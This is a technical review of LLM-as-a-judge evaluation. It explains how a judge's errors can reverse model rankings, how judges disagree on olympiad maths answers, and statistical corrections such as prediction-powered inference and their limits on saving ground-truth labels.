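| 7 | Wrong | Right | Right | Neither |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Only A |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both |

The judge accepts nine of A's ten answers and seven of B's ten, so A scores 90% and B scores 70%. A's true score is 70%, and B's is 90%.

The same count works for any numbers. Let a be the judge's accuracy and b the accuracy of a model that gets right everything the judge gets right. The model matches the judge on the questions that both get right, a share of a. It also matches on the questions that both get wrong, a share of 1 − b, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Therefore

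judged score = a + (1 − b).

A perfect model therefore scores a, the lowest score any such model can get, while an exact copy of the judge scores 100%.

Real models do not fit this pattern perfectly, because a stronger model usually misses a few questions that the judge gets right. Suppose model B leads model A by x points on questions the judge gets right and by y points on questions the judge gets wrong. B's true lead is x + y, but its judged lead is x − y, so the judge ranks B above A only if x is larger than y. If both models solve nearly everything the judge can solve, they can differ only slightly on those questions. Most of the difference between them then has to come from questions the judge gets wrong, where improvement lowers a model's judged score.

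The effect is smaller on multiple-choice questions. If a model's wrong answer matches the judge's wrong answer with probability m, the judged lead is x − m × y. With four options and random mistakes, m is one third.

Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, using as the answer key the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right. They made fictitious models by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with correct ones, which raised its accuracy by 5 or 10 points. When scored against GPT-4's answers, the improved versions ranked below the original. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% right, to rank the ten models that led the benchmark in July 2024. The order changed a great deal, though it did not reverse completely.

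Both tests used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge could not learn from the solutions it graded. The effect should be weaker for a judge that reads the solutions.

### High agreement does not protect the order

A judge with 84% accuracy can still reverse the ranking of two models, as can any judge that is less than 100% accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and grades models against its own answers. One model gets those 95 right and one more, and another gets those 95 right and four more. The judge gives the first model 99 and the second 96, although their true scores are 96 and 99. For both models, the judge's verdicts match the ground truth 95% of the time.

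The judge's bias on a model can be as large as its disagreement rate, in either direction. Dorner and colleagues use this to work out how far apart two models must be for the judge to be sure to rank them correctly. A judge with 90% agreement could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so only a true difference of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. Leading models often differ by two or three points. To guarantee the right order for a two-point difference, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model. These are worst cases, and a tester may be able to rule them out by knowing something about the judge's errors beyond the agreement rate.

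Low agreement does not necessarily make a ranking wrong either. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. It ranked the ten leading models almost perfectly. Its errors were independent of the models' errors, so a better model's extra correct answers fell mostly on questions the judge got right. By the formula above, 6 points of a 10-point lead count in full and the other 4 count against the better model at a third of their weight, so the judged lead is about 4.7 points.

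A real judge with 84% accuracy can rank models less accurately than an artificial judge with 60% accuracy, because the quality of the ranking depends on whether the judge tends to get the same questions wrong in the same way as the models it grades.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

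Choosing a judge from another company did not remove the problem. On the HELM data, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by only about 2 points. Each standard deviation of a model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points, and by more still if the other model was accurate too. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

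The study's other finding, that a model used as the answer key overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, held for the best model from each developer. The reason is that

judge bias = share of wrong answers the model has in common with the judge − share of questions that only the model gets right.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks answers correct when they match its own. A weak model with a true score of 50 is right on 5 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, so it loses 5 points. If 60% of its 15 wrong answers to those questions match the judge's, it gains 9 points and scores 54. A strong model with a true score of 90 is right on 12 of the 20, so it loses 12 points. If 60% of its 8 wrong answers match the judge's, it gains about 5 points and scores about 83.

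In this example, the judge shrinks the gap between the models from 40 points to 29 but keeps their order. The order reverses only if the judge's penalty for stronger models grows faster than their true scores, which requires most of the better model's extra correct answers to be on questions the judge gets wrong. At a match rate of 60%, the order flips when more than about five eighths of the better model's net lead comes from those questions. This is unlikely for a weak model and a strong one, but quite possible for two models that are both stronger than the judge.

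### Two judges of the same olympiad answers

Ballon and colleagues tested whether changing the judge alters the ranking of leading models. They started with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice, edited 647, and set aside 247 that a judge could not fairly grade against a short answer, for example because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems.

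Two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, graded the answers. Omni-MATH trained Omni-Judge, a small model, for this purpose. GPT-5 mini is a cheaper version of GPT-5, which is one of the five models under test. Both judges could see the correct answer while grading. The last two columns show the score from Omni-Judge minus the score from GPT-5 mini, in percentage points.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
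|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while Omni-Judge ranked Kimi K2 Thinking first and Gemini third, just behind GPT-5. Chance does not explain why Gemini and Kimi switched order. The 95% confidence intervals extend only about one point either side of each score, so the gap between the two models is clear under both judges.

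The disagreement also grew with difficulty. Switching judges moved Gemini relative to Kimi by less than 2 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 16 points on the hardest quarter. The choice of judge therefore matters most on hard problems, which provide most of a leaderboard's information because they separate the best models.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was wrong. They left out 14 cases in which the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected GPT-5's answer of (3 + √93)/6, which equals the reference answer of 1/2 + √93/6.

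Other comparisons were much harder. One problem was to find the smallest value that a certain sum can take when the numbers 1 to n are reordered. The reference answer was an unsimplified sum, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. With the help of five leading models, the mathematicians confirmed that the two answers were equal. GPT-5 mini had accepted GPT-5's answer, but Omni-Judge had rejected it.

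The 96.4% figure covers only disputed answers. The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, and if they were right whenever they agreed, Omni-Judge's overall error rate on that model was around 7%. Its errors also went in both directions. The numbers imply that it rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These differences mostly cancelled out, so GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point, and comparing just those scores would have made the judges seem interchangeable.

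### What the olympiad test leaves open

The experiment in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* does not fully support the paper's title. Ballon and colleagues did not measure how many of the problems either judge could solve, so the capability gap is unknown. Omni-Judge differs from GPT-5 mini in training, size and prompt, and any of these could explain its errors.

The scores also do not suggest that Omni-Judge simply penalises stronger models more. It scored Gemini, the best model according to GPT-5 mini, 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. But it scored Kimi, the second best, almost no lower, and the two weakest models 4 to 6 points lower. How each model writes its final answers may matter more than its ability, because Omni-Judge failed mainly at recognising equal expressions.

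GPT-5 mini's results arguably support using a weaker judge. It is a smaller version of one of the models it graded, and the mathematicians found it at fault in only 3 of the disputed cases where the problem and reference answer were both sound. A judge somewhat weaker than the models it evaluates seems able to check answers against a reference quite reliably. However, both judges had the reference answers, so the study provides little evidence about ranking models without them.

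GPT-5 mini was the better judge, but it did worse than Omni-Judge when the reference answer was wrong. Of the 14 such cases in the sample, GPT-5 mini gave the wrong verdict in 9 and Omni-Judge in 5. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly found infinitely many, among them 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because it had been instructed to trust the reference, and Omni-Judge accepted it for mistaken reasons. A judge that follows a wrong reference marks correct answers as errors, and this will happen most often to the strongest models.

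### Small judges that pick the better model

*From Calculation to Adjudication* provides the best evidence that weaker judges can rank models. Eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered three sets of maths problems, then compared the worked solutions in pairs without a reference answer. The researchers counted whose solutions each judge chose more often. The large judges consistently favoured the model with the higher true score, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for more than 90% of the pairs of models.

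Some of these judges were far weaker than the models they ranked. Llama 3.1 8B solved 21% of the competition problems, while six of the other seven models solved between 31% and 74%. A judge that accepted only answers matching its own would have struggled to rank these models.

Most of the pairs were easy to rank, though. The two models' accuracies in the study were within 5 points of each other in only about one pair in ten. A judge that ranked all the other pairs correctly and guessed at random on the close ones would have been right about 95% of the time. So the result is little evidence of how well a weaker judge can rank neighbouring entries at the top of a leaderboard.

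The judges' success also came partly from a tendency to favour the generally better model, even when its answer was wrong. The effect was large on problems that only one of the two models had solved. When Qwen 2.5 14B was right on a competition problem and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B was wrong, Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct solution 95% of the time. On school maths problems where Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, it chose the correct solution only 15% of the time (3 of 20 verdicts). Those 20 verdicts are a small sample, and a few could reflect errors in the answer key, but the trend held across all the pairs of models. The difference in ability between the two models accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

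This bias doesn't harm a ranking and may even help it. Suppose only model A solves 100 of the problems and only model B solves another 40. If a judge picks A on 90 of the first group and 34 of the second, it favours A by 124 to 16. That greatly exaggerates A's true lead of 100 to 40, but it still correctly ranks A first.

The researchers suggest that better models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the style. If so, the ranking is right only when the models that write more convincingly also give better answers. A developer who taught a weak model to write like a strong one could raise its rank without making it better at maths. The researchers therefore recommend using judges to compare models over many problems, and advise against relying on single verdicts.

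A judge's own wrong answers lower the rankings of stronger models, while its preference for their style raises them. The first effect is larger when the judge's answers serve as the answer key, but the second can be larger when the judge reads full solutions and chooses between them. Neither effect guarantees the right order for two strong models with similar styles and a small difference in accuracy.

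### Ceilings on automated leaderboards

Leaderboards that use a judge and a fixed opponent have also had a different problem: their scores bunch together as models improve. AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, had each model respond to 805 instructions. GPT-4 compared every response with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the leaderboard reported how often each model beat it. The leading models soon won more than 95% of the time.

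A common model of pairwise contests explains why the scores stop being informative. If d is one model's lead in ability over its opponent,

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Adding 0.5 to d raises a 50% win rate to 62% but a 95% win rate only to 97%. A harder opponent brings win rates closer to 50%, where the same improvement changes them more.

AlpacaEval's second version did this by making GPT-4 Turbo the opponent, and it also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge. The developers later added a correction for length, since judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Arena-Hard, from the team behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, changed in a similar way. Its first version, in 2024, had 500 difficult prompts, an early version of GPT-4 as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The 2025 version had new prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini as the opponent for most of them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini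 2.5 as judges.

Changing the opponent does not remove the ceiling that the judge's errors place on scores. If the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, a model that gives the better answer every time still scores only 90%. Stronger opponents also make the answers closer in quality, and irrelevant features sway judges most when the answers are close. When the judge and the opponent are the same model, as in AlpacaEval's second version, every model that scores above 50% is one whose answers the judge rates above its own.

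Replacing the judge raises that ceiling, but only for as long as a better judge is available.

Benchmarks with answer keys can have ceilings too. Ballon and colleagues examined the 61 Omni-MATH problems that originally came with a picture. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On a problem that asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge gave it none. A perfect model would lose points on such problems, so scores on the uncleaned benchmark level off below 100%.

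### Letting the models examine one another

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* proposes a way to rank models when nobody can write an answer key or follow a whole solution. The judge only has to decide whether a specific alleged error is real.

The researchers tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question per area, for 352 questions in all. The researchers kept a question only if no other model found a confirmed fault in it or in its author's answer. The other models then attempted it, and the author could accept each answer or name an error in it. For each disputed error, the two models could argue for up to five turns each, and then the other models voted. If the vote was not unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided. They spent about 90 hours on these decisions.

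A statistical model turned the outcomes into a ranking by giving each answering model a strength β and each question a difficulty θ. It sets the chance that an answer survives at 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ))). Part of θ is attributed to the model that wrote the question, so the method also measures how good each model is at setting hard but solvable problems. The ranking of answering strength agreed fairly well with results from three maths competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85).

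The researchers then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering, produced nearly the same ranking. The lowest Kendall correlation was 0.93, so at most one of the 28 pairs of models changed order. This is impressive for so weak a judge, but the test was fairly easy because four of the models were well ahead of the others and the adjudicator had no influence on answers that the question's author accepted.

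The design moves the difficulty from the judge to the critics. An answer counts as correct if no critic finds a fault that the adjudicator confirms, so an error that every critic misses raises the model's rank. The researchers looked for such errors by comparing pairs of surviving answers to the same question. Only 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But leading models would also rarely contradict each other if they made the same mistakes, and accurate models do tend to share their errors. The method also needs subjects in which errors can be clearly identified, which excludes much of the writing and advice that people use judges to evaluate.

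### Guessing ability from correct answers

Another design uses problems that all the models can already solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) showed judges two correct solutions to the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model. Each judge was one of the best models of the previous half-year, and it assessed newer models. The researchers used comparisons between older models of known ability to work out how strongly each judge's preferences reflected real differences. They then used the judges' verdicts to predict how well the new models would do on harder problems.

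Across 16 new models and four subjects, the average squared error was 0.26 on the study's ability scale. A baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones had an error of 1.37. The error did not detectably grow as new models moved further beyond the best of the older ones, which is encouraging for weaker judges. But in separate analyses of each subject, the advantage over the baseline was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

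The judges seem to have used more than superficial features, because predictions based on features like length and the frequency of hedging words did not clearly beat the simple average. But they did not always check the substance. On one physics problem, a judge twice preferred the stronger model's solution for its rigorous derivation. The derivation wrongly gave the sum of the squares of 1 and −1 as 1, and the judge missed the mistake both times.

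A judge that infers a model's ability from how the model works can fail when models start working differently. In early 2025, the tested models included, for the first time, some that reasoned at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated these models' maths ability, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other new models. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37.

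## How many ground-truth labels a weaker judge can replace

A tester can correct a biased judge by measuring its bias on a small set of answers with ground-truth labels, then subtracting that bias from its scores on a much larger set. This removes the bias, but if the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the evaluated model's answers, they can replace at most half of the labels the tester would otherwise need, and in most experiments they have replaced far fewer.

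### Subtracting the bias

The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers from a new model and accepts 83.4% of them. Experts label another 500 answers, which the judge also grades. The experts mark 452 as correct and the judge accepts 420. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores on the unlabelled answers, which gives 83.4%.
2. Estimate the judge's bias on the labelled answers: (420 − 452) / 500 = −6.4 points.
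3. Subtract the bias, which gives 83.4 + 6.4 = 89.8%.

For N answers that only the judge has graded and n answers with labels,

estimate = average judge score on the N answers + average of (true score − judge score) on the n answers.

On average the second term cancels any bias in the first, whatever errors the judge makes. The errors do affect how precise the estimate is:

variance = Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − true score) / n.

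Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term, so the second, which can be large, shrinks only with more labels. Suppose the model's true score is 0.90, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.88 and a true negative rate of 0.58. The agreement rate is then 0.85 and the judge bias is −0.066. The variance of the difference between the two scores is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, or 0.15 − 0.004 = 0.146. The variance of the true scores is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Using the judge in this way would therefore make the estimate less precise than averaging the 500 labels alone.

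A tuned version of the method avoids this by mixing the two estimates:

tuned estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × average of the labels.

When verdicts are plentiful, the best weight λ is the covariance of the true and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores, here 0.0414 / 0.138 = 0.30. The estimate from the labels alone is 90.4%, so the tuned estimate is 0.3 × 89.8 + 0.7 × 90.4 = 90.2%. If the judge's verdicts contained no information, λ would be zero and the tester would use only the labels. In practice the tester also has to estimate λ from the labels, which adds some uncertainty when there are few of them.

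### At most twice the labels

The sample efficiency factor is how many times more labels one would need to reach the same precision without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that, with ρ for the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores,

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The tuned estimate approaches this limit as the number of verdicts grows. In the example, ρ² is 0.0414² / (0.09 × 0.138) = 0.14 and the factor is 1.16, so 500 labels with the judge are as precise as 580 without it. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, with randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better unless it uses information about the questions or answers beyond the scores.

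A factor of 1.16 makes little difference to a comparison between leading models. If two models score near 90% and differ by 2 points, a tester would need about 1,800 independent labels per model for that gap to equal two standard errors. With this judge, the tester would still need about 1,550.

The paper's main theorem covers judges that are weak relative to the evaluated model. If the agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the model's true score, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. The example meets this condition because the agreement rate is 0.85 and the model's true score is 0.90.

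A useless judge that accepts every answer agrees with the ground truth exactly as often as the model is right, so the theorem applies to any judge that agrees with the ground truth no more often than this one. The algebra is the same if right and wrong are swapped, so the limit also holds for a model that is mostly wrong, if the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than one that rejects every answer.

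The limit of two comes from the best case. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge also gives 10 wrong verdicts. The judge helps most if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and its 10 errors are all rejections of correct answers. The tester can then trust the 80 accepted answers, leaving only the 20 rejected ones in doubt. Half of those are wrong, so they contribute a variance of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge. The factor is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. If the model and the judge each made only one mistake in 100, it would be 1.98.

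A judge that misses errors saves fewer labels. In the yes-or-no set-up that reverses rankings, the factor is at most 1.125, and for a judge with 84% accuracy it is below 1.01. A judge that accepted 90% of answers at random would save no labels, even though it would have no bias on this model and an agreement rate of 82%.

### Experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues used real models' answers to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. On MMLU, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as answer keys for a range of models. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

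On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers, with experts' choices as the ground truth. The factor by which its judgments reduced the number of expert labels needed came close to two for some of the six evaluated models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

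These models are now old, and on the two question-answering benchmarks the judge never read a solution.

A judge might be more informative if it reported how confident it was. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU by scoring each evaluated model's answer with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to that answer. This consistently raised the factor. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

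To extend the theorem to such graded scores, they first recalibrate the scores so that, for example, answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. They then replace the agreement rate with the average probability that the recalibrated score gives to the true verdict. If this average is no higher than the evaluated model's true score, the factor for prediction-powered inference is again at most two. Unlike the result for yes-or-no verdicts, this one does not rule out a better method.

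### Savings with 2026 models

The newest large test showed little improvement. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to up to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions and 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. This gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model on each benchmark.

They used a different correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It estimates the judge's error rates from labelled answers and solves for the true score:

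true score = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate),

where the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. In the earlier example, this is (0.834 − 0.42) / (0.88 − 0.42) = 0.90. The denominator is Youden's index, and dividing by a small index magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

With this method, using a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best result was a factor of 1.45, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the ground truth on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its factor was 0.25, so a tester would have needed four times as many labels as without a judge. Claude was the stronger model in this test, answering 87% of the questions correctly compared with GPT-5.5's 81%.

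Part of the problem is the estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than even untuned prediction-powered inference. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version is as precise as the best alternatives in large samples.

The formulas also show how much a better estimator could have helped. With random labels and unlimited verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen factor is ρ² / (1 − ρ²), exactly one less than the factor for tuned prediction-powered inference. Choi and colleagues' version of the Rogan–Gladen factor is slightly more favourable because it assumes the tester can choose how many right and wrong answers to label. Adding one to their figures therefore gives an upper limit for the tuned method. That method could not have reached a factor of two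 in 50 of the 56 MMLU-Pro pairs or in any MMMU-Pro pair, and Claude's factor on GPT-5.5 could not have exceeded 1.25. The judges saw only the option each model chose, so they might have done better if they had also seen its reasoning.

Verdicts also cost money. In the six MMLU-Pro pairs where judging saved labels, it was cheaper than labelling alone only if the price of a human label exceeded a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

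Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three rivals. Each match-up had 414 to 494 comparisons, and the estimators used human votes for a tenth of them. The tuned method gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. Those 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added very little.

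### Tasks where judging is easier

The factor can exceed two if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes e times as many mistakes as the model, with e no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/e. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore reach a factor of at most four.

A weaker judge could still be useful here if checking is easier than solving, as some claim. The table applies the formula for ρ² to error rates from earlier experiments and to a hypothetical, very accurate judge.

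| Judge | True score | True positive rate | True negative rate | ρ² | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lenient judge in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback | 0.925 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without help, in Han and colleagues' solar-cell study | 0.204 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| Kong and colleagues' trained proof judge, if half the proofs are valid | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.71 |
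| Invented accurate judge | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 4.5 |

Claude and the proof judge both make fewer mistakes than a judge that always gives the same verdict, so the theorem's limit of two does not apply to them, but both still fall short of two. The proof judge comes closest, which supports Dorner and colleagues' suggestion that training a specialised judge can help when there is enough data.

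An accurate judge can also become less useful as models improve. If the invented judge kept the same error rates but graded a model with a true score of 0.98, its factor would fall from 4.5 to 1.8. The model would make only 2 mistakes in 100 answers, about as many as the judge.

For a judge that does better than chance, ρ² cannot exceed Youden's index, so the index gives a quick upper limit on the factor. Lin and colleagues' judges had an average index of about 0.12 on the MMLU-Pro questions they could not solve. A judge with that index has a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 1.14, which means it can replace at most about 12% of the ground-truth labels on those questions.

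### Choosing which answers to label

The theorem assumes that the tester labels a random sample. Stratified sampling instead divides the answers into groups and samples each group separately. A judge that is weaker than the evaluated model overall may be stronger in some groups, and it could exceed the limit in those groups.

Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups among MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor varied between subjects but stayed below two in all of them. When Claude and Llama judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

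Another approach is to label more answers where the judge is less reliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how much this saves. A study that would need n* labels without a judge needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) with one, however many verdicts it collects, where ρ² measures how well the judge predicts human ratings. For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60 labels, and a study with 2,000 verdicts needs 65. Kim then considers two groups of answers with different values of ρ². If the values are 0.8 and 0.1, labeling more answers from the less reliable group saves up to 12.9% more. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the additional saving is only about 2%.

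In a simulation, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, likewise found little benefit from choosing labels non-uniformly. Choosing them uniformly at random gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the ideal allocation, which a tester could not know in advance.

The evaluated model's own confidence can be as useful as a judge. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 how likely each of its MMLU-Pro answers was to be correct, grouped the answers by that figure, and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated score was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.76 for a simple random sample. A simple random sample would therefore need about 1.26 times as many labels to match the grouped sample, which used no judge. The confidence figures only had to be related to whether the answers were right, even if they were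 inaccurate. Taking the same number of labels from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists further extensions, such as labeling more of the answers the judge is uncertain about or combining several judges. These may improve on a single judge's factor.

### Assuming the judge's error rates

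A tester who already knows the judge's error rates can save many more labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* shows that the factor is then 1 + (N/n) × ρ², which keeps growing as the judge grades more answers. In the running example, 10,000 verdicts and 500 labels give a factor of 1 + 20 × 0.14, or about 3.75, and the standard error falls from 1.34 points to 0.69.

The assumed rates may be wrong. If the tester assumed a true positive rate of 0.90 when it was really 0.88, the estimate would be nearly 3 points too low, which is four times the new standard error. Collecting more verdicts would not remove this bias, and would give the assumed rates more influence over the result.

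The practical method in that paper therefore assumes only that each rate lies within a range estimated from the labelled answers. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Also grouping answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. In the main tests, however, the judge was much larger than the evaluated model. Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged one with 7 billion.

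*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates for the simpler task of deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of acceptable answers. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5% of answers, so the tester compares the share the judge actually flags with 12.5%. The method also allows for uncertainty in the error rates, which are again estimated from labels.

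### Reusing error rates from another model

Jain and colleagues corrected a new model's scores with error rates measured on other models. Ameur and colleagues derive the bias that results if the rates differ. If b is the new model's true score, TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and J is Youden's index on the old model, the corrected score is off by

[b × (new TPR − old TPR) + (1 − b) × (old TNR − new TNR)] / J.

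Suppose the new model is stronger and the judge misses more of the new model's errors, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In the running example, the judge's true negative rate falls from 0.58 on the old model to 0.38 on the new one. The correction then overestimates the new model's score by 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.46 = 4.3 points, enough to rank it above a better model.

Fiedler saw a much larger error on the MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points. Fiedler shows that if prediction-powered inference used one model's labels to correct another's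 score, removing the bias would turn it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with the same instability.

AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, may be even harder to judge with reused rates. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore score too low. In their own semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents, reused rates gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 runs. Labelling a random sample of each agent's work kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

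Allowing the error rates to vary with the kind of work helps only where the labels cover that kind. In one example, the tester had no labels for the kind of work that made up 20% of what an agent did, and so could conclude only that the agent's true score lay between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true score was 52.5%, but extrapolating from shorter attempts gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

### Correcting a judge without labels

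Some testers try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, using the judge's verdicts alone. They fit a statistical model in which the chance that the judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on

(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B),

where c measures the preference for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that no number of comparisons can determine c. If long answers win more often, the judge may favour length or the long answers may be better. Adding some multiple of length to every answer's quality and subtracting the same multiple from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data fitted every value of c equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

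The usual software still returns a value for c because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helps when this is roughly true, but it removes real differences in quality when better answers also tend to be longer.

One remedy for a judge's preference for longer answers is to show it the same content in a short and a long version. Another is to use a few answers with trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking. With at least 10 such answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 simulated decisions. Correcting for verbosity helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers in a set, but made no difference for the strongest judges. The correction addresses a preference for style but cannot supply knowledge that a judge lacks.

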